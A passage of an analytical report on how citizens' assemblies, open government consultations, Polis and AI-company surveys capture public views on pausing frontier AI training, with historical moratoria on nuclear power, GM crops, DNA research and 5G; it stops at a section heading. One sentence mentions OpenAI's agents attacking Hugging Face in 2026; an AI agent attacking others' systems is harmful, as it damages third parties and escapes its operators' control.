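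Positions moved even though these were among the best-known disputes in American politics. The parties have had much less time to harden their positions on AI, though CBS found a 27-point gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who wanted companies to stop or slow down. In Meta's 2023 forum, people who had never used a chatbot were more cautious at the start than users, and the gap generally narrowed as each group moved towards the other. This is only a weak parallel, because chatbot users and non-users are not political rivals and neither group had been told that the other was harming the country.

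### Which features make the difference

In a later version of his essay, Sunstein (2000) concedes that groups in deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, do not systematically become more extreme. He attributes this to the setting, in which organisers present materials that set out the competing claims of fact and value on each issue. Participants who arrive knowing only one side's arguments therefore read the other side's too.

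Choosing participants by lot also makes it unlikely that everyone at a table agrees. Moderators stop the most confident people from doing all the talking. Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to agree on a verdict, so they feel less pressure to go along with the group.

No experiment described here removed these features one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown. This makes it hard to apply the results of America in One Room to citizens' assemblies, which have only some of the features. Members of the EPFL assembly had to produce a common text and settled some choices by voting in a joint session. A member who privately wanted something stronger, or nothing at all, could have gone along with the rest. An assembly on frontier training could guard against this by also having members answer a private questionnaire before and after the discussions.

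Organisers sometimes use the word "assembly" for events with a different membership. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly" in spring 2026, at which 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities and the wider public recommended a standing citizens' assembly on AI. Professionals at such an event may know far more than members of a mini-public, but their agreement is weak evidence of what the population would think.

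### Who accepts the invitation

Fewer than 1 per cent of the households that received EPFL's letter had a member who attended. The organisers compared the volunteers with everyone who had answered the questionnaire. University graduates made up 49 per cent of the volunteers and 44 per cent of all respondents, while people on the right of the political scale made up 7 per cent of the volunteers and 11 per cent of respondents. The weighted lottery partly corrected these differences, and graduates were 37.5 per cent of the final group.

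A lottery can only correct for what the organisers measure and decide to balance. Only a tenth of the people who got the letter responded, and the organisers suspect that the subject put off some who felt they did not know enough about AI. If people's willingness to give up two weekends depends on how worried or enthusiastic they are about AI, a group can match the population in age, sex and schooling and still be too worried or too enthusiastic. Meta's forum has the same weakness on a larger scale, since only 9.4 per cent of the people YouGov first interviewed took part.

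Organisers can check for this problem more easily than they can solve it. They can ask everyone they invite about a pause in the first questionnaire, then publish how the eventual members' answers compare with those of the whole group. For an issue this contentious, they could also add views on a pause to the characteristics that the lottery balances.

### How much the briefing decides

After learning about AI, people tend to like it more. EPFL's members reported a statistically significant increase in how favourably they viewed it after their four days, though there was no control group. At Meta's 2023 forum, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by between four and nine points in all four countries. Another deliberative poll, which had a control group, covered using AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and help decide parole. Participants became more supportive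 as they learned about each case, according to Stanford's CDDRL, a research centre on democracy.

People who attended the Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also learned about AI, but they came away more worried, so fear of AI may not simply come from ignorance. That audience was not a mini-public, but the contrast suggests that whether people become more or less worried depends on what they learn about. An afternoon on medical diagnosis and an afternoon on losing control of AI could both be accurate, yet they would probably leave the same person with different views on frontier training. Someone could also come away thinking that AI is both more useful and more dangerous than they had supposed.

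At EPFL, the main speaker worked for the centre that organised the event, and the members later recommended long-term funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example of who should receive it. Although this looks bad, the recommendation could reflect trust that existed before the assembly, when 57 per cent of questionnaire respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. Members also rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. The rating is reassuring about how the organisers treated the arguments that came up, but it is weaker evidence about whether any were left out, because members could not easily notice that an argument was missing.

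Some advocates of public deliberation are open about the results they hope for. Siu writes that companies and governments should include the public's voice "not to slow innovation, but to ground it in lived experience". Rose, who works at IBM, expects public involvement to "ease anxiety, and boost adoption" (*Toward Representative AI Governance*, 2026). Neither remark shows that anyone biased a briefing, and Stanford's outside reviewers are a real safeguard. But a forum that people hope will increase the use of AI is a poor place to find out whether the public wants less of it, and a forum run by PauseAI would be no better.

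Presenting arguments for and against a pause, as is usual, might not be enough. A balanced briefing on whether to halt training for six months could still leave out other options, such as pacing or an emergency suspension, and so be unfair to people who prefer them. The simplest protection is to let members write their own proposals, as EPFL did, and to include speakers who disagree about whether there should be a slowdown.

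### Whether the change lasts

After a mini-public ends, its members return to the same friends, newspapers and politicians as before. According to PolicyEd (2022), an educational site of Stanford's Hoover Institution, participants in America in One Room moderated their attitudes in the short run and were more likely in the long run to take part in civil society. The site also includes a question for readers about why people "ultimately went back to their old views".

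The researchers dispute that the effect disappeared. In Persuasion, they report that participants, unlike the control group, voted in the 2020 presidential election largely according to the policy preferences they held after the weekend. They also report that a later event on climate and energy had a similar effect on the midterms. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) links the difference in voting to greater political engagement.

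Both accounts could be true. A vote for president is a choice between two parties, so it doesn't show whether someone still holds the views on refugees or taxes that they reached a year earlier. A person could return to their old views on most of the policies and still follow politics more closely and vote differently. Those changes are good for a democracy, but a weekend's results are a reliable guide to what people want a year later only if the policy views last.

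People's views on AI could go out of date even if they remember everything they learned. The EPFL assembly finished in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It would be reasonable if the attack changed members' views on limiting what AI systems may decide for themselves, but a survey a year later could not distinguish that change from forgetting unless a control group answered the same questions.

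## What open consultations and online platforms collect

The EPFL assembly in Switzerland heard from 40 people over four days. Governments that want to hear from more people usually hold an open consultation. Canada's drew over 11,300 participants in October 2025, and the United States received more than 10,000 submissions earlier that year. Both governments assumed in their questions that they wanted more AI, and both heard only from people who chose to reply.

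### Why a large response can mislead

Suppose a country has a million adults and 5 per cent of them strongly want a pause. If 2 per cent of those 50,000 people answer a consultation, they send 1,000 replies, and if 0.1 per cent of the other 950,000 answer, they send 950. People who strongly want a pause then make up 51 per cent of respondents but 5 per cent of adults. Doubling the response from both groups would leave the 51 per cent unchanged, so a record number of replies doesn't make the percentages more reliable.

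The error could also favour the other side, since AI companies can pay staff to write replies. Canada allowed 30 days for its consultation, and Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, argues that short deadlines favour people with time and resources and are hard for small businesses, civil society groups and people with full workloads to meet.

Self-selection matters less when a government is looking for arguments, because an argument's merit doesn't depend on how many people make it. One respondent can point out a flaw in a proposed pause that no pollster had thought of.

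### Canada's 26 questions

Canada's industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked 26 questions on eight topics to gather ideas for a new national AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reprints them. The ministry asked, for example, how government and industry could "accelerate responsible uptake" of AI and what support would help Canada's AI companies "own the podium". Three questions were about safety and public trust. The ministry did not ask how fast AI should develop or whether companies should train more capable systems.

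Most of the survey's questions were about growth, skills and infrastructure, but one was about how to address AI's risks while building trust, and another was about emerging security threats. The campaign group OpenMedia was therefore a little unfair when it complained that the survey asked "almost nothing" about harms and risks (OpenMedia's *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest*).

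Respondents wrote their answers in their own words, so they could have asked for a pause on frontier training anyway. The Canadian Bar Association came close in its submission, *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. In answer to a question about trust, it argued that Canada should be ready to "prohibit or pause" deployments with unacceptable risks, such as live biometric surveillance, unless strong safeguards are in place. This would restrict how organisations use AI but would not stop companies from training more powerful models.

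About 83 per cent of participants answered as individuals and 17 per cent for organisations. They gave about 64,600 answers, an average of fewer than six each, so most people skipped most of the questions. Quebec has more than a fifth of Canada's population but supplied only 7.6 per cent of the respondents who gave a location. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, a web page with the same title as the report, lists information technology as the most represented sector, at 35 per cent, but that share is based only on the 1,860 participants who named a sector, about a sixth of the total.

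### How the answers became a summary

ISED used several AI models to sort the answers into themes, and human reviewers checked the results. The ministry says the system put at least 90 per cent of answers in the right category. If it misplaced 10 per cent, that would be about 6,460 answers. If 1 per cent had asked for a pause, that would be only about 646, so even a fairly accurate system could miss the request.

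Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views. In his example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan raise a concern about one immigrant neighbourhood, and the software files them under "community impact" or drops them. Something similar may have happened to Canadians who wanted a pause. ISED's report doesn't mention a pause or a moratorium, but describes calls for a "cautious, evidence-based approach", which could mean anything from a product label to a ban. It is also possible that hardly anyone asked for a pause. Readers can't tell, because the report gives almost no figures for how many people held each view.

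The ministry published the answers themselves in a dataset whose catalogue entry is dated 2 February 2026 (ISED, 2026). A researcher could search it for words such as "pause", "moratorium" and "slow down", then read the matches to see what each person meant.

The technology news site BetaKit searched the dataset for other words. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports that 35.6 per cent of entries mentioned economic benefits and 34.6 per cent mentioned harms, and its headline describes the public as divided. But one entry could count towards both totals, for example if the respondent wanted Canadian companies to grow under strict privacy rules. The near tie could therefore come from people with mixed views as easily as from two camps. Some of the questions also contained words such as "ethically" and "risks", which respondents may simply have repeated.

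ISED's summary similarly divided respondents into supporters who were optimistic about AI and critics who were sceptical, although nobody had asked them to choose a side. A summary can therefore reduce responses to yes or no even when the consultation avoided yes-or-no questions.

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist thought the government's summary hid disagreement. ISED had also commissioned reports from a task force of 28 experts. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) found that some of them wanted regulation quickly while others feared it would slow AI adoption and hurt Canadian companies, but the summary presented trust as a goal everyone shared. Geist relied on AI summaries himself. His evidence comes from the experts' reports, so it doesn't show that ISED treated the public's answers the same way.

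### Refusing to answer

In an open letter, more than 160 organisations and experts rejected Canada's consultation and refused to validate it. According to the copy published by BCCLA, a civil liberties association in British Columbia, they wanted a deadline in February 2026, a more representative task force and an unbiased survey. Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto, quotes the letter's description of the process as a "facade for manufacturing consent".

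Their refusal shows how a convener's questions can affect who replies. If people who dislike a consultation's premise stay away, the answers will make that premise look more popular than it is, and its critics will have a weaker presence in the official record, even if they had good reasons to stay away.

The critics organised a People's Consultation on AI instead, which drew 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*. One parents' group objected that public discussion treats AI as inevitable. But these participants were also self-selected, and the organisers weren't neutral. The full title of their launch announcement, ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI*, includes the words "Government Regulation of AI Needed".

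Canadian politicians also heard the demand for a pause through committee testimony. Krueger told the House of Commons ethics committee that "we need immediate action to slow or pause AI development internationally", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. A committee hears only a few witnesses, but each can reject the terms of the debate, and members can question them about it.

Canada's next consultation on AI, which opened in July 2026, left less room for such a demand. It was about transparency, including how people can tell when they are dealing with an AI system. ISED's discussion paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, invited views on other issues only if they were "related to AI transparency".

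### The American request for comments

In February 2025 the US government asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) said the plan would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering companies. President Trump had already set that goal in an executive order.

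Despite this aim, the American request made it easier to propose a pause than Canada's questionnaire did. The request had no list of questions, and respondents could write up to 15 pages on "any relevant AI policy topic". Suggested topics included model development, risks and international collaboration. A campaigner could have outlined a treaty, including its thresholds and inspections.

NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments, posted 10,068 of them online. A short search found no official summary, so it is unclear how many asked for a pause or what officials thought of those requests. GovTech's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan* reports that the comments generally urged the government to prioritise risk management and human rights, but gives no count. The government had promised only to consider the comments. The plan it published that July was mainly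 about speeding up AI innovation and building more data centres.

| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1–31 October 2025 | 6 February–15 March 2025 |
| What the government asked | 26 questions on eight topics | Which policy actions should have priority |
| Responses | About 64,600 answers from over 11,300 participants | 10,068 submissions |
| Who responded | 83% individuals, 17% for organisations | Companies, public bodies, non-profits and others, with no official breakdown found |
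| Where a pause would fit | Answers about trust or risk | Anywhere in the submission |
| Official summary | An AI-assisted report that does not mention a pause | None found |

The wording of other American requests shows that the question can change with the government. Under President Biden, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked how to "harness the benefits and mitigate the risks of AI" in its *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Under President Trump, OSTP (2025) asked which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI. A supporter of a pause could have answered the 2023 question directly by proposing one as a way to reduce risk. The same person could have answered the 2025 question only by defending existing rules or objecting to the question.

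### How Polis looks for agreement

Polis is an open-source online platform that lets participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The convener introduces the subject and usually adds a few statements to start. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can't reply to statements, which makes it harder for a few angry people to dominate the discussion.

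The software records the votes in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It compares the rows, places people who voted alike near one another on a map, and divides the map into groups. It can find more than two groups, and nobody has to say which side they are on.

Polis then looks for statements that win support in every group. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies these shares together. It adjusts the estimates slightly so that three votes out of three don't count as 100 per cent. The table shows the calculation, without the adjustment, for two invented groups, of 900 and 100 people.

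| Statement | Agree in the group of 900 | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree overall | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should pause frontier training for six months | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Outside evaluators should be able to inspect AI companies | 80% | 75% | 79.5% | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 |
| AI should benefit everyone | 97% | 95% | 96.8% | 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.92 |

An ordinary count would rank the pause slightly ahead of inspections, but Polis ranks inspections far ahead because most of the smaller group rejects a pause. The method also reduces the distortion from self-selection. If campaigners recruited another 9,000 people with the larger group's views, the scores would stay the same, provided the software still found the same two groups. But Polis can't correct for people who never take part, since a group with no participants has no effect on the scores.

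Each vote is close to a yes-or-no choice, but a person's votes together show their position in much more detail. Votes of "agree" or "disagree" on 20 statements can combine in over a million ways (2²⁰). Amodei, for example, could agree with a slowdown and with embedded evaluators but disagree with a pause, and he would then appear on the map apart from both Krueger and Trump.

Like polls that ask about one policy at a time, Polis doesn't show which of two policies people prefer if they agree with both. A participant could fix this by adding the statement "I would rather have mandatory standards than a pause". The statement that AI should benefit everyone has the highest score in the table but is the least useful, because almost anyone can agree with it. A convener who reported only the areas of agreement could make a bitter dispute look settled.

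### Uber in Taiwan

Taiwan's best-known use of Polis was in 2015, when the government had to decide what to do about UberX, whose drivers carried passengers in their own cars without taxi licences. The consultation ran through vTaiwan, a project in which volunteers and officials use online tools to work on new laws.

The participants soon split into one group that mostly supported Uber and another that mostly opposed it. As they added statements, they found things both groups wanted, such as proper insurance and fair treatment of drivers. About 95 per cent agreed that the government should use the opportunity to push taxi companies to match Uber's quality of service. Officials then discussed the most widely supported statements with Uber and taxi associations at a livestreamed meeting.

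In 2016 Taiwan's government created a new class of taxi with licensed drivers that passengers could book through an app and that did not have to be yellow. A vote on whether to allow or ban Uber would not have offered this option. The dispute continued after this compromise, and Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after the government raised fines. It returned two months later and worked with licensed car-rental companies.

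A consultation on frontier training like the one Taiwan held on Uber might find agreement on inspections or on a trigger for an emergency halt, but the results would be harder to turn into policy. Taiwan could license drivers on its own roads, but most governments have no authority over the companies that train frontier models. Uber's supporters could also keep the app while its critics got licences and insurance, whereas a person who wants all frontier training to stop gets little from a compromise that lets it continue.

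### What AI companies have asked

AI companies have also invited public input, though mostly about their products. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels relays Landemore's account of these exercises. Landemore advised OpenAI on one of them and has proposed a three-stage global consultation.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The project was called Collective Constitutional AI, after the "constitution" of written principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow. Researchers trained a model on the public's principles and found it less biased in some areas than one trained on Anthropic's own. The organisers recruited participants to resemble the population, so self-selection was less of a problem than in an open consultation.

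The result suggests that public input can improve a model, but it didn't change how Anthropic writes its rules. A small internal team wrote the new constitution the company published in January 2026, with help from outside experts and the model itself. Landemore wants the company to let the people who live with the consequences help revise it.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also from 2023, funded ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. The teams built and tested ways of asking the public what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. Landemore complains that the programme "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". The prototypes could show which methods work, but OpenAI had not promised to hand any decision to the public.

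In its largest exercise, in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week, across 159 countries and in 70 languages. It asked, among other things, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Unlike a survey form, an AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions. But the exercise included only Claude users, so it left out people who avoid AI because they fear or dislike it, and they might be the most likely to favour a pause.

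Like Meta's forums, these projects asked how AI should behave or what people wanted from it, not whether companies should build more capable systems. The answers don't show what participants thought about that question, because someone who wants chatbots to protect privacy could support either a faster pace or a complete halt. A participant in Collective Constitutional AI might have proposed that companies stop training frontier models, but a chatbot can't follow that as a rule. The organisers would have had to ask about the company's own conduct to get an answer the company could use.

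AI companies could ask a huge number of people whether to slow down. OpenAI alone reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. However, a company would have an interest in the answer, and would probably also write the question and summarise the replies. Its AI tools could add further bias. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which put questions from an international survey of values to 25 leading models and found that their answers were often more extreme than the average person's. This is a good reason to have people check an AI-written summary against the original answers, though it doesn't prove that the models would distort one.

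### A citizens' track at the United Nations

The United Nations created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025 as a forum for governments and other groups. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to add community assemblies and a global citizens' deliberation to it. The campaign's interim secretariat is Connected by Data, which convened Britain's People's Panel on AI. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and groups from India and Uganda.

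The campaign published a white paper around the time of the Geneva talks in July 2026 and recommendations for the next Dialogue later that month. In September it held workshops online and in American cities to design a toolkit for people who want to run assemblies in their own communities.

A citizens' track could include people who have no say over the companies in California or Beijing, even though a pause or a fast pace would affect them too. But local groups that volunteer to hold an assembly will select themselves, much as individuals do in a consultation, unless the organisers choose the places and the members by lot. The Dialogue also has no power to stop a training run.

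The campaign's stated goals are about who takes part in AI governance and don't include a pause or any particular speed of development. A toolkit with questions only about how AI affects a community would produce useful evidence about jobs, schools and public services. If the organisers also want to know how fast people think frontier training should go, they will have to ask that and explain what the different answers would mean.

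## What earlier moratoria on other technologies show

People in several countries have voted or advised on whether to halt nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and other technologies. The seven cases here differ in how the public took part. They can't show how often moratoria succeed, because they leave out the many moratoria on which nobody consulted the public.

| Case | How the public took part | Who wrote the options |
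|---|---|---|
| Sweden, nuclear power, 1980 | Advisory referendum with three options | The political parties |
| Switzerland, nuclear power, 1990 | Two binding yes-or-no votes on one day | A party and a campaign group |
| Switzerland, GM crops, 2005 | One binding yes-or-no vote | Farmers, environmentalists and consumer advocates |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, DNA research, 1976–77 | A review board of residents | The board itself |
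| Britain, GM crops, 2003 | Open meetings and small recruited groups | Organisers, after workshops with the public |
| France, 5G mobile networks, 2019–20 | A citizens' assembly on climate | The assembly's members |
| Oregon, various laws, from 2010 | A mini-public that advises voters | Whoever proposed the law |

### Three options and two nuclear policies

Sweden's parties agreed to hold a referendum on nuclear power after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in the United States. In January 1980, parliament passed a law setting out three proposals, known as Lines, for the vote in March. The official record, Statistiska centralbyrån's *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980), gives the proposals' wording and the result.

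| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors allowed | Up to twelve | Up to twelve | The six already in service |
| Closure | As fast as jobs and prosperity allow | As fast as jobs and prosperity allow | Within ten years |
| Main additions | None | Public ownership of nuclear plants, energy saving, local safety committees | No uranium mining, no reactor exports |
| Share of votes | 18.9% | 39.1% | 38.7% |

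The other 3.3 per cent handed in blank papers.

Lines 1 and 2 had the same text on the front of the ballot paper, and Line 2's additions were on the back. The conservative Moderate Party backed Line 1, the Social Democrats and Liberals backed Line 2, and the Centre Party and the Communists backed Line 3. A common explanation for the extra ballot paper is that the Social Democrats did not want to campaign alongside the Moderates, who could not accept public ownership. That may be too cynical, since many Social Democrats did want public ownership. Either way, two of the three options had the same number of reactors and the same timetable, and none would have kept nuclear power permanently.

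All three Lines promised to end nuclear power, so on paper nearly 97 per cent of voters supported a phase-out. Yet Lines 1 and 2 allowed twelve reactors when only six were running. Most people who voted for a phase-out therefore voted to let the number of working reactors double first. The campaign leaflet *Därför linje 2* presented this as the sensible way to phase out nuclear power, which would first be used for 20 to 25 years to reduce the country's dependence on oil.

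Supporters of the slower timetable were split between Line 1 and Line 2, which nearly put Line 3 first. Line 2 beat Line 3 by 22,433 votes out of almost 4.8 million. If 22,434 of Line 2's supporters had chosen Line 1 instead, Line 3 would have come first, although 58 per cent of voters would still have wanted the slower timetable. A ballot on frontier training could have the same problem if it offered a pause and two versions of a slowdown that differed only in who owned the data centres.

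*Efter folkomröstningen*, an editorial in the conservative journal Svensk Tidskrift, expressed hope that Sweden's 1980 referendum would end nearly seven years of political paralysis over nuclear power. The vote did settle whether the finished reactors could start. It wasn't binding, but the parties had promised to respect it, and parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor. By 2010, Sweden had closed only two of its twelve reactors, and parliament that year allowed companies to replace old reactors with new ones. Ownership of the plants had also hardly changed, so Sweden ended up with something closer to Line 1, the least popular proposal, than to Line 2, the winner. Setting the closing date 30 years away had given later politicians plenty of time to change their minds.

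### Two questions on the same day

The Swiss voted on two separate proposals on nuclear power instead of choosing one of three options. Menzi (2010), in *Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg*, traces both proposals to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. The Social Democrats wanted to close the existing nuclear plants step by step. A campaign group that had been fighting a planned plant at Kaiseraugst asked only for a ten-year halt to licensing new plants. Its supporters called this a *Denkpause*, a pause for thought. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, opposed both and thought a moratorium would cut the country off from technical progress.

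On 23 September 1990, 54.5 per cent of Swiss voters accepted a moratorium on new nuclear plants, and 52.9 per cent rejected a nuclear phase-out. *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 23. September 1990* (Buri and Schloeth, 1991) reports how survey respondents said they had combined their two votes.

| Phase-out | Moratorium | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 266 |
| No | No | 191 |
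| No | Yes | 83 |
| Yes | No | 9 |

All but nine of these 549 people voted consistently with a scale running from closing the plants, through a pause, to no new limits. The 83 people (15 per cent) who wanted only the pause decided the result. These shares are approximate because the survey overstates support for the moratorium, which 64 per cent said they had backed. But the official count also shows about 131,000 more votes for the moratorium than for the phase-out.

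These 83 voters were more often men, people under 40, and people of the centre-right with no party. Sixty per cent thought the country would go on needing nuclear power. More than half voted for the moratorium even though they agreed with the government's main warning, that it was a first step towards giving up nuclear power. Among all yes voters on the moratorium, the most common reason was to gain time for research into other sources of energy.

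About two-thirds of voters had made up their minds weeks before the vote, and Buri and Schloeth describe two closed camps for whom nuclear power was a matter of faith. A middle course can evidently win in such a debate if it is on the ballot and neither camp has a majority. If voters had been offered only the phase-out, the vote would have produced no new limits.

Asking two questions doesn't guarantee that voters will tell them apart, though. In 1984 the Swiss voted on two energy proposals with different contents, and support for them differed by only 0.8 percentage points. In 1990, 37 per cent of those who could describe the proposed nuclear phase-out expected the plants to shut immediately, although the organisers had suggested 2030. That mistake may have reduced support for the phase-out, just as the belief that a pause would switch off ChatGPT may reduce support for an AI pause.

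The moratorium then ended on time. In 2003 almost 60 per cent of voters rejected an extension, and two-thirds rejected closing all the plants by 2014, according to Swissinfo's *Voters throw out nuclear ban*. Voters later also rejected a plan to shut the last plant in 2029 (Fortune, 2016). But in 2017 they approved an energy law that, like the moratorium, blocked new plants and let the old ones keep running.

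### A five-year pause that is still in force

Another Swiss moratorium has lasted about 16 years past its deadline. Parliament had rejected several proposals for a halt while it was writing a law on genetic engineering, so campaigners took the question to voters (Menzi, 2010, *Denkpause bei Gentechprodukten*). They proposed a five-year ban on importing or selling GM plants and animals intended for farming. On 27 November 2005, 55.7 per cent of voters and every canton accepted the proposal, which took effect the same day (Bundeskanzlei, 2006).

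Many Swiss voters misread the question in the 2005 vote on a GM moratorium. A survey after the vote found that 68 per cent thought it was about a general ban on GM products. Of those who voted no, 13 per cent had meant to reject genetic engineering and so should have voted yes. If they had all done so, support would have risen to about 61 per cent. The misunderstanding did not change the result, but it leaves some doubt about whether voters knew they were choosing a pause or thought they were choosing a ban. gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 27. November 2005* found that people thought this vote mattered less than an earlier one on stem-cell research, and suggests that this may be because the moratorium was temporary.

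The opposing campaign, the Überparteiliches Komitee "Gentech-Moratorium NEIN" (2005), called moratoria temporary bans and accused the organisers of secretly wanting a permanent one. It also complained that the proposal did not specify what anyone should do during the five years, much as Amodei later complained about the 2023 letter on AI. The government addressed the committee's complaint within a week of the vote by launching a research programme on the benefits and risks of GM plants, and it later proposed extending the moratorium to November 2013 so that the researchers could finish, according to a government paper on admin.ch.

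The researchers found no environmental risk peculiar to GM crops. Parliament still extended the moratorium to 2017, citing continued opposition, according to a later paper on admin.ch. The reasons changed again when the government, the Bundesrat, proposed an extension to the end of 2025, arguing that new genetic techniques had raised questions that would take time to regulate. In 2024 a parliamentary committee saw that the replacement law would not be ready and suggested two more years. Parliament settled on five, after the lower house voted for it by 153 to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025).

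The moratorium now runs to the end of 2030. A draft law would let farmers grow some plants made with the newer techniques after a risk assessment, naturalsciences.ch reports. *Gentechnikrecht im Wandel*, a policy paper from the University of St. Gallen, argues that growing evidence of safety is a reason to reconsider the moratorium itself. Campaigners, by contrast, submitted a petition with 137,000 supporters for a popular vote on stricter GM rules, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss anti-GMO initiative handed in at Bern*.

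Opponents of the 2005 GM moratorium were right that it would last, but this doesn't prove that its organisers were dishonest, since parliament chose to renew it each time. The nuclear moratorium expired partly because its supporters had to win another popular vote to extend it, while parliament could extend the GM moratorium by amending a law. Voters also worried about running short of electricity, whereas few Swiss shoppers were asking for GM food.

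Quinnipiac's poll question on AI described a halt that would end after a safety evaluation. Swiss researchers did that kind of evaluation for GM crops, and the results were reassuring, but the Swiss halt on those crops continued. A pause that is meant to end after an evaluation therefore needs a rule specifying which results would end it.

### Residents who wrote the conditions

In 1976, Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists in the field feared that an altered microbe could escape and spread disease. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is, put a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and later extended it. Less risky work could continue. The city also set up a review board to advise on what to do next.

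The city manager appointed the board's members instead of drawing lots, so it was not a mini-public. But the members were residents who did no such research, including a nurse, a structural engineer and the head of a heating-oil company. They spent several months questioning scientists and held a mock trial between the two sides. The philosopher Sheldon Krimsky, a member, describes the board's work in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982).

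In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under stricter conditions than the national guidelines required, including extra safety tests and oversight by a city committee. The members also wrote that the value of knowledge does not justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens are willing to accept it. The council made the recommendations local law the next month, and the moratorium ended.

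This is the clearest case of a pause that gave people time to write rules and then ended. The board could start from the national guidelines, which had appeared the previous summer. It also had a fairly narrow task, which was to judge the danger to public health in one city. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the conditions evidently did not drive the work away for long. A board of strangers chosen by lot might not have been as unanimous, and the council might not have trusted it as much.

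### Two answers from one debate

In 2003 the British government paid for a national debate, "GM Nation?", on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. The independent board that ran it first held workshops in which members of the public described the issue in their own words, and used the results to write the discussion material. That summer, anyone could attend one of several hundred meetings or fill in a questionnaire.

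About 37,000 people returned the questionnaire, and more than half of them did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. Because these respondents had selected themselves, the organisers also recruited 77 people who had not been involved. They met in small groups, spent two weeks learning about the subject and then met again. According to the board's report, *GM Nation? The Findings of the Public Debate* (2003), they were less hostile than the questionnaire respondents and more often undecided. They saw more possible benefits, especially in medicine and for poor countries, but as they learned more, they became more doubtful about growing GM crops soon.

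A separate survey suggests that the open meetings exaggerated the opposition to GM food. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*, found that just over a third of the British public opposed it, while about as many were neither for nor against it. Few people actively supported it, so public opinion did lean the way the meetings indicated, but the meetings gave almost no sign of the large undecided group.

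Both the open meetings and the recruited groups opposed early commercial planting, but in March 2004 the government decided crop by crop, relying mainly on field trials of the effects on wildlife. It refused GM beet and oilseed rape, and agreed in principle to one type of GM maize under conditions. The German company Bayer withdrew the maize within weeks, complaining about the conditions. British farmers therefore grew no commercial GM crops. Most participants had wanted this outcome, but it resulted from Bayer's decision, so it is not evidence that the government obeyed the debate.

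### A moratorium the assembly added itself

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 people chosen by lot over nine months from October 2019. The government set the goal of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The members wrote the measures, with help from lawyers and other experts. Their 149 proposals included a moratorium on 5G mobile networks until researchers had assessed the effects on health and the climate.

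Nobody had convened the French members to discuss 5G, so the case shows that an assembly can raise the idea of a halt even when its organisers have not offered one. The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland was similarly free to make its own proposals on AI, but did not propose a slowdown. What members propose probably depends on what they hear. The French members spent months on ways to reduce emissions, and a network that would encourage people to use more data and buy new phones was an obvious target.

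President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without a filter", to parliament, to voters in a referendum or directly into regulations. In June 2020 he rejected three of the 149, but not the 5G moratorium. Yet in September the government began auctioning 5G radio frequencies as planned, and Macron mocked opponents of the technology by comparing them to the Amish, a religious community that shuns much modern technology. The government did not wait for the evidence that the members wanted to see. A French climate council published its estimate of 5G's emissions that December, and the health agency, which considered new health risks unlikely, published its assessment the following April.

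The members might still have been wrong to ask for a halt, and the health assessment partly supports that view. But the government could have explained its refusal when it rejected the other three proposals. Members later gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work as a whole.

### A mini-public that advises voters

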